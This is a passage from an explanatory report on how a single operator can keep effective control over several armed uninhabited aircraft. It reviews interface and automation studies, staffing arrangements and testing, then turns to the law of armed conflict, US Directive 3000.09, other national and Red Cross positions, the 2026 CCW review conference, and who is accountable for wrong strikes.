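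To an observer, a needless intervention looks the same as a necessary one. The operator who had heard about the anti-aircraft gun was right to overrule C's software, and the operator who called D back was wrong, but both rejected what the software had rated the best available plan. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to reconstruct what the operator knew and what information the software had at the time.

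## Which designs help the operator keep control?

A design can help the operator of several aircraft by shortening commands, automating some work at busy moments, showing the reasons for the system's proposals, or making it easier to catch up after a distraction. Dividing the work among more people can also help, but all these remedies can cause failures of their own.

### Commands given as plays

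An operator who instructs each aircraft separately may run out of time. A play is a task for several aircraft that the designer defines in advance and the operator starts with one command. If the operator calls an "inspect" play on the vehicle by the wood, the software might send aircraft C in low, move A to the other side and leave D searching. The operator can add limits, such as staying south of the wood, and leave the rest to the software.

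*Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* applies this idea to mission planning for uninhabited aircraft. It argues that the operator and the software need a shared model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The operator can then give an order at any level, from a whole inspection to a single step.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which one person supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Participants used plays, set waypoints by hand or did both. The paper reports that the flexible interface improved performance. However, this kind of game tests how well people move a team rather than how well they identify a target.

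Some situations don't fit any play, so designers also offer commands that fall between a play and manual flying. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one called the "noodle", a bendable line that extends from the aircraft's symbol on the map. The operator shapes the line with stick and throttle, and the aircraft follows it. Setting a path typically took less than a minute, which would save about 90 per cent of the operator's attention compared with flying it by hand, though the flying time was estimated rather than measured.

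A play can fail when the operator misremembers what it includes. For example, "Inspect" might usually keep an aircraft over the far side of the wood but leave that side uncovered when B is low on fuel. A preview of the new routes would show the gap, but only if the operator takes the time to look.

### Automation that adjusts to the workload

A fixed level of automation may leave the operator overloaded at one moment and bored at another. In adaptive automation, the software changes the level, for example when the operator's performance drops, whereas in adaptable automation the operator changes it.

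Ruff and Calhoun summarise several experiments on a simulator for controlling multiple aircraft. In one, the software took over more of the image analysis when participants did badly across five types of task, and gave work back when they did well. Participants did better on the images and on other tasks than when the level of automation was fixed. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people with more help also scored better and so rarely met the condition for getting work back. The researchers then made it easier to return to a lower level, and participants still did better on the images.

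A later experiment with 24 people casts doubt on the reason for the benefit. The level changed with performance in one group and at set times in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the improvement may have come from the change itself, perhaps because it renewed people's attention. The experiment doesn't settle the question, since the groups were small and the level changed more often in the performance group.

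When participants could set the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen but slightly slower with the images. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose management by exception, and less extraverted ones management by consent. Letting each operator choose may therefore be reasonable for sorting images, but an operator's personality should not determine whether a strike needs approval.

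The new danger is a mode error like the one suspected in the Strasbourg crash. An operator may believe that C is waiting for approval after its software has switched to acting unless the operator stops it. In a follow-up to the experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, with a heavier workload, mixed levels of automation again worsened performance. At the higher level of automation, participants also became complacent and missed a routing error that followed a run of correct routes.

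#### The 2019 adaptive ground station

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested a station that adapts the display but not the level of automation. Thirty people each supervised six simulated aircraft on reconnaissance and strike tasks. When an aircraft entered a mission zone, the participant searched a photograph for a target, represented by a text box, and clicked to report it or fire. If there was no target, they clicked to decline.

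The adaptive station showed the time left for each task and turned the panel red in the last five seconds. It also marked which aircraft to deal with first, based on eye-tracking data, the time left and the participant's usual speed.

| | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
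| Tasks completed wrongly (the difference) | About 7% | About 7% |

The last row suggests that the adaptive station helped people reach more photographs in time but not judge them more accurately. Even the two-point rise in correct answers is uncertain, because Lim and colleagues report the p-value as 0.002 in one place and 0.064 in another. Participants rated the colour change as the most helpful feature and the priority marker much lower, so a simple colour cue may account for much of the gain.

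A priority marker based on time can also misdirect attention. It may direct the operator to a reconnaissance photograph with four seconds left when the operator should spend the full ten seconds remaining on a strike decision.

### Displays that show the software's reasoning

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile but not the evidence for that classification. A transparent display shows the reasons for the software's recommendation, the predicted outcome and the level of uncertainty.

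In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uninhabited vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a best plan and a second choice, and participants used three displays that revealed different amounts about the recommendation. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload did not. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also found that transparency need not add to workload, but showing uncertainty did not raise trust further.

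Operators should distrust a wrong plan, so more trust is not always desirable. Designers also should not rely on which display operators like best. In the evaluation *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, even though this seemed to make it less usable.

#### When explanations overload the operator

Explanations take time to read, and several aircraft may send them at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations using five 90-second recordings of simulated search missions. Each of 78 online workers watched one recording, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist at about the same time as another reported a person. Of the online workers, 64 per cent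 understood both events when the explanations were short, compared with 48 per cent when they were detailed. About 16 online workers saw each recording, so the difference amounts to two or three people.

People can also understand a report without checking it. There was no real mist in either recording, but only two of the seven experts spotted the error in the version with short explanations. Only about 20 per cent of the online workers reported looking at both drones' video. In another recording, with a single event, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted the mistake.

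Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. That goes beyond their evidence, because they had no recordings without explanations for comparison. Their recommendation to leave out operational details, such as exact changes in speed, is easier to defend.

They also showed detailed explanations only when the software had low confidence. This gives the operator less to read, but the operator then scrutinizes the software's confident mistakes least. For target decisions, the display should show the evidence, including the full picture around the vehicle, even when confidence is high.

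### Displays that show limits

An ecological display draws the area that aircraft B can reach and still get home on its remaining fuel. The operator can see directly whether the far side of the wood is in that area, without having to work it out from a fuel reading of 18 per cent.

van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*, tested such a display with ten people and three to six simulated aircraft. The areas to watch mostly lay beyond radio range, so participants had to position some aircraft as relays. Circles on the map showed how far each signal reached. Of 60 runs, participants completed 20 without losing any points for broken links or aircraft too close together. In seven runs, they lost more points than they gained.

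Participants usually found a suitable strategy and relied heavily on the circles. They had more trouble with batteries, because the display showed each battery's level but not when the aircraft would have to leave. When a relay went home, every aircraft beyond it could lose contact. The circles also led participants to treat the signal as either present or absent and to place relays at the very edge, where a small change can break the link. Van Lochem and colleagues suggest shading that fades with the signal. The results show where the display fell short, but not how much it helped, because the study did not test a conventional display.

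*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) adapts the approach for a fighter pilot, in an example with eight uninhabited aircraft. Bars show the plan's chance of success, its risk and how well it meets the objectives. Icons below the bars are grey when all is well and turn yellow or red when something goes wrong, and the pilot can click for details. When the software proposes new plans, their bars and icons appear side by side. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots.

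Such a display suits a pilot with little time to look at it, but an icon turns red only if the software detects a problem. If C has misclassified a truck as a launcher, every icon may stay grey.

### FleetScape

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents the whole mission as a three-dimensional model that the operator sees through a headset, as if on a table. The model shows buildings, routes and drones in one place, so the operator doesn't have to combine a map with separate camera views. The operator can select a drone to zoom in on it, then fly it by hand or redraw its route.

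Six experienced drone pilots used the model to inspect simulated buildings for seven minutes with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers ran SAGAT, the pause-and-question test, three times in each session, sometimes while drones had lost satellite navigation.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
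| Workload rating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

As the number of drones grew, pilots still understood the overall mission fairly well but lost track of which drones were in trouble, mostly between five and ten drones. With 15, they stopped improving routes and mostly reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

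Xu and colleagues treat five to ten aircraft as the practical range, but the lower end is safer if the operator must know each aircraft's condition. The study was small, did not compare the display with any other and did not cover military missions. When a drone lost satellite navigation, its realistic miniature appeared in the wrong place, and the pilots needed the camera view for precise flying.

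### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who returns to an aircraft has to find out where it is, what its camera shows and what has changed. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for switching between camera views. The display pulls back from the first aircraft's picture to a computer-generated overview, moves to the second aircraft and zooms in, instead of cutting directly between the two pictures. People made better decisions about where to point the second camera when they had this aid. The results favoured letting the operator control the overview.

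The fully automatic version of this transition took about 7.5 seconds, which is too long if the operator has ten seconds to stop an attack. The computer-generated landscape also won't show a person who has just walked out of the wood. Automatic view changes can disorient the operator. An early version of FleetScape automatically centred, rotated and followed the selected drone, and pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission.

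Alerts help if they specify what the operator should do. When a drone in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings could not return safely, its panel blinked with a request for manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. However, an alert can distract the operator from a more important decision, and operators may come to assume that nothing is wrong when there are no alerts.

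A replay could show the operator what happened while they were looking elsewhere. At four times normal speed, two minutes of events take 30 seconds to watch, while the live situation keeps changing. A short list of changes, such as "B left the far side of the wood 90 seconds ago", is quicker to read. But it omits anything the software did not recognise as an event, so the operator also needs access to the recorded video.

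### Commands in ordinary language

A language model could let the operator type or say "watch the wood until dark and keep away from the village" instead of setting routes. Like plays, this would shorten commands, but the operator would not have to remember fixed names. Developers entering the Pentagon's competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator are working towards this, but the results are unpublished and so cannot yet support any claim about operators' performance.

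Evaluations should measure how often the software carries out an order the operator didn't mean, and how often the operator notices. Favourable opinions are weaker evidence. For example, nineteen operators of uninhabited aircraft gave good ratings to an older prototype, described by Ruff and Calhoun, in which a spoken command could start a play. The ratings show that the idea appealed to the operators, but not whether they would notice if the software carried out the wrong order.

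Commands in ordinary language are often vague. "Keep away from the village" could mean 200 metres or two kilometres, and the software may choose a distance without the operator's input. The software should therefore draw its interpretation on the map before the aircraft move. A written summary is a weaker check because it can repeat the operator's words even when the planned route crosses the village.

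### Sharing the work among several people

If no display makes the workload manageable, the remaining option is to add people or reduce the number of aircraft.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator has a separate group | One person knows each aircraft's recent history | One operator is overloaded while another has little to do |
| Operators share all the aircraft | Whoever is free can help | Conflicting commands, duplicated work and neglected aircraft |
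| One person manages flight and routes, another assesses targets | The assessor can study a picture without interruption | The assessor may not learn that an aircraft has moved |
| A reserve operator joins in busy periods | Spare capacity is available for surges | The reserve operator needs time to understand the situation |

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs who shared simulated ground robots. Some had only six bomb-detecting robots, while others also had eight mine-clearing robots. With both kinds of robot, pairs found only slightly more mines than people working alone, averaging 30.5 against 28. The second person mainly provided spare attention. Each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported less mental work and time pressure.

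Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots less equally found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. Typically, one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. This is only indirect evidence for giving flying and target assessment to different people, because the tasks were different, and few pairs took part. Sharing control also created a risk, because either person could command any robot, and a robot given conflicting orders followed the last one. With armed aircraft, a late "continue" from one person could cancel the other's "stop", so a stop command should remain in force until someone deliberately lifts it.

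Whetten and colleagues also simulated two operators with five robots each and one operator with ten. The two operators did better, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication between them. The simulation assumes that extra attention improves a robot's work, but busier operators in Hart's experiment sometimes disrupted the automation. The stronger reason to keep spare capacity is that it lets someone respond when several aircraft need help at once.

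#### What a handover costs

Suppose a reserve operator takes over two of six aircraft at the start of the busy hour described earlier, when each aircraft sends 25 requests an hour and each request takes 40 seconds. Those two aircraft create about 33 minutes of work an hour. If the first operator spends three minutes explaining the situation, the handover saves time only if the busy period lasts more than about five and a half minutes. The other four aircraft may also go unanswered during the explanation.

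The reserve operator should therefore follow the mission before the surge begins, and take over aircraft that are not in the middle of an attack. Both operators need to know exactly when responsibility changes. The one handing over could name the aircraft, its task and any open approvals, and keep control until the other operator has repeated these details back.

#### When each person relies on the other

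Adding a second reviewer can make checking less reliable if each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking. Suppose that one careful reviewer catches six out of ten wrong identifications and misses four. Two equally careful reviewers who make independent mistakes would together miss fewer than two on average. If both relax and each catches only three, they would together miss about five.

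The team can assign each judgement to a named person. If two people must judge the same target, each should record an answer before seeing the other's, and the team should pause the strike if the answers differ.

### How to test an oversight design

A realistic test uses a simulator and introduces failures without warning the operator.

| Injected failure | Good response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
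| The software labels a truck as a launcher | Refuse the strike or get another view | Wrong targets stopped, and correct targets refused |
| A, C and D request decisions at the same moment | Deal with the most urgent and hold the others | Answers that reach each aircraft in time |
| The link to C fails after the operator approves a strike | Recognise that an abort may not arrive | Time to notice, and whether the operator knows what C will do |
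| D's camera freezes without an alert, a silent failure | Stop relying on the picture | Time to notice, and decisions based on the old picture |

The test should measure the time from the start of the failure until the correction takes effect, not until the operator first looks at the right screen. An operator who recognises a truck one second after the last chance to abort has noticed the error too late to stop it. The test should also include correct proposals that look doubtful, because otherwise an operator could score perfectly by rejecting every proposal.

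Existing experiments cover parts of this. FleetScape injected navigation failures, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used false identifications, but their participants watched recordings and could not stop anything. A full test would combine the failures, since a wrong label is harder to catch when two other aircraft need help. It would also give a comparison group the same failures with a simpler design. Without their clock-driven comparison group, the adaptive automation researchers might have credited the whole improvement to the timing of the changes.

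Rare failures require long tests. If operators catch all of 30 wrong identifications, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If only one identification in 100 is wrong, a test needs 3,000 identifications to include 30 errors. At one a minute, that takes 50 hours, or two hours each for 25 operators. More frequent errors would shorten the test but would also make the operators more watchful.

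#### Why average mission success is a poor substitute

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong. One operator checks carefully and sometimes refuses a correct target, while another approves all 1,000.

| | Careful operator | Operator who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved | 950 of 990 | 990 of 990 |
| Wrong targets stopped | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 95.9% | 99% |
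| Wrong strikes | 1 | 10 |

The average is better for an operator who provides no check. Real results can mislead in the same way. In FleetScape, the fleet covered more than twice as many inspection points with 15 drones as with five, but the pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell by more than a quarter.

Averages across operators also hide differences between them. If nine operators stop every wrong strike and a tenth stops none, the average stop rate is 90 per cent, but the aircraft under the tenth operator have no effective human check.

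## What do law and policy require of the operator?

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. These duties apply even when the weapon is autonomous, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, although no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. National policies add rules on how armed forces design, test and use them.

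### Duties in an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. The United States has not joined it but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
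- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If the operator of the four aircraft selects the launcher by the wood, the duty falls on the operator and anyone who ordered the strike. If a commander approves attacks on any launcher in the valley before dark, the commander has to judge the risk to civilians before a launcher has appeared. In both cases, an operator who sees a tractor approach the target may have to abort the attack if the abort control still works.

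The law does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, since that would rule out ordinary artillery shells. But a planner who expects jamming to cut the link has to judge the attack as if nobody could stop it, which calls for more caution about where and for how long the aircraft may strike.

### Why no treaty sets a number of aircraft

No treaty limits how many aircraft one operator may supervise. Legal duties apply to each attack, and the number of aircraft a person can handle depends on the task. A limit of four, for example, would let one operator run four simultaneous strikes in a town but stop them from watching an empty sea with five aircraft.

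The duty to take feasible precautions should apply to the staffing decision as well as to the operator's final check. States generally understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Suppose an operator with 12 aircraft has five seconds for each picture and approves a strike on a tractor. Without a numerical limit, the operator's government could argue that no further check was feasible in five seconds. But the commander who assigned 12 aircraft to one person created the time shortage, and is also among those who planned the attack.

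In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) prohibit a person from acting as remote pilot of more than one at a time without a waiver. Light shows with hundreds of drones fly under such waivers. The strict limit is workable because applicants can show the regulator that a particular operation is safe. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. These would cap the fleet a company could fly under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation. For package delivery, the cap would be 100 active aircraft. It is unconfirmed whether these rules have taken effect.

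### What Directive 3000.09 asks of designers and commanders

American military policy contains no such number either. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have defended the word as flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Human Rights Watch objects that it is unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

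The directive is more specific about the operator's controls. The interface must show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules help prevent mode errors but help less with target identification. The directive calls for technology and data that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, but they could be engineers examining records afterwards, while the operator sees only a cropped picture and a label.

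Testers must check the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator again. Software changes made after initial operational testing require further tests. The military services must also make sure that operators understand what the automation can and cannot do, and certify that they have had the training to exercise appropriate judgment, which would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

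The directive sets no maximum workload, no minimum time for a decision and no share of wrong targets that an operator must catch. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum reliability thresholds for the autonomy, but the software could meet these even when the operator is overloaded.

#### After a lost link

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and other platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause.

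Other parts of the 2023 text partly replace the deleted rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If C's designers want it to pick a new launcher when the link fails, C has an autonomous mode, which senior officials must normally approve. The old version also allowed autonomous weapons after a review, so the deletion changed the policy less than it appears to. But the old rule directly limited what the aircraft could do when communications failed. The same result now depends on how designers classify the aircraft and what they intend it to do.

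#### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive exempts four kinds of use from this approval, which the table illustrates with hypothetical cases.

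| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | C attacks the launcher that the operator selected |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or mass attacks, and engage only equipment | Guns at an airbase shoot down incoming drones unless the operator stops them |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and engage only equipment | B shoots down a drone that is about to ram it, unless the operator stops it |
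| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A finds an enemy radar and jams it |

Sending the four aircraft to attack any launcher in the valley fits none of the exemptions, even if the operator can stop each attack. On-the-loop control of an offensive strike therefore needs senior approval, while on-the-loop defence often does not. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the third exemption, which dates from 2023, had made armed robots easier to develop, as long as they defend themselves against equipment and not people. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

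The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell how much the review restrains the armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not other unintended harm. This objection is weaker, because the full definition includes unacceptable collateral damage.

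### Why a person need not approve every strike

The directive requires judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to exercise it immediately before each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit, and senior officials can approve a weapon that then selects targets by itself. Horowitz is therefore right that the often-cited requirement for a human in the loop does not exist.

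Newer military doctrine is moving further from such a requirement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The revision says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is on-the-loop control. It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing current practice, but the department could change that practice without rewriting the directive.

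The 2023 directive is the latest version known to be in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the most recent update. The White House ordered a revision in June, but no published one is known. An unpublished revision is possible, as the targeting doctrine shows. The order also calls for yearly reviews and for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct what it does. An operator on the loop could meet that standard without approving anything in advance.

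CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should explicitly cover software that directs many aircraft. In a swarm, each drone may only attack the target it receives, while a program elsewhere chooses all the targets. Reviewers who examine only the drones could miss that program. The existing definition depends on what a system does, so reviewers could already apply it to such software, but an explicit rule would make the software harder to overlook.

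### British, Chinese and Red Cross positions

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance, so Britain does not require a person to approve every strike either. The policy rules out some weapons in principle, whereas the American directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning any category. In practice, both policies depend on what officials consider appropriate.

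China has proposed banning a much narrower group of weapons. In papers for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. A weapon with a working stop button would not fit that description, even if its operator had no time to use it.

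The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further than any of these three governments. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it has called since 2021 for limits on the types of target and on where, how long and at what scale they are used. It also wants people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time, and it would bar their use where civilians are present. Under these rules, the four aircraft might be allowed to attack launchers in empty country for an hour, but not in a town, even with an attentive operator.

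"Meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, has no agreed definition. The United States prefers "judgment", and the 2023 directive dropped several uses of "control". An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the word had raised questions about its exact meaning. The preference is partly justified, because an operator can judge a target correctly without being able to control a missile in flight. But an operator who discovers a mistake after launch needs control to correct it.

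### The 2026 Review Conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews reported that, before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. It is unconfirmed whether the agreed elements keep that wording.

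The conference ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, explains that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The instrument could therefore end up as a voluntary code.

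Most participating governments wanted binding rules. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. At least 35 of those states do not belong to the convention.

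Supporters of a treaty argue that armed forces are already using the technology and that diplomacy is too slow. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and warns that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals. Opponents reply that existing law covers every attack. The United States has also argued for voluntary commitments, although its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support.

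A strike on a known civilian is already illegal, as the opponents of a new treaty say. But existing duties give little guidance on how much an operator must see, or how long before a strike a commander may make the judgement. A treaty could settle both questions, but only for the states that join it. After talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, other governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

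The ICRC (2021) called the previous review conference a missed opportunity too. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, considers the new mandate a significant achievement because it keeps a binding treaty possible. Stop Killer Robots calls the mandate "watered-down".

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

In 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle does not specify which humans are responsible.

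The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that the nearest operator may take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a valve had stayed open, and the light on their panel showed only that it had received the command to close.

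An operator can fairly be blamed for a wrong strike if they had the relevant information, enough time, a working control and the freedom to refuse. If any of these was missing, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever failed to provide it.

| What happened | The operator's share | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saw children beside the launcher and approved the strike anyway | Large | The commander, if they knew or should have known that the operator did this |
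| An aircraft filmed the children, but the display cropped them out | Little or none | The designers, and the officials who accepted the display |
| The operator had 12 aircraft and five seconds for each picture | Small, unless they hid the overload | The commander who set the number and the pace |
| Tests showed that the software mistakes trucks for launchers in snow, but the operator never learned this | None | Those who withheld the result, and a commander who knew of it |

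Such mistakes often aren't crimes, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. In October 2015, an American gunship crew killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building. Some of the aircraft's communications failed during the mission. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges because its investigation found that the attack on a hospital was unintentional.

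Command responsibility, the usual reply to the worry that the operator alone will be blamed, is only partly convincing. The doctrine makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, but software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed one. A commander can still be directly responsible for ordering an unlawful attack, and the military can discipline a commander who gave one operator too many aircraft. The American directive supports such discipline because it requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its design, testing and operator training.

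Designers are harder to hold liable. American courts often shield military contractors from lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that hid poor test results would have a weaker defence. If government officials knew about a system's weakness and bought the system anyway, they are largely responsible.

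A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of new weapons, and American policy requires similar reviews. Victims can rarely enforce a claim in court, so payment often depends on politics. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting liability.
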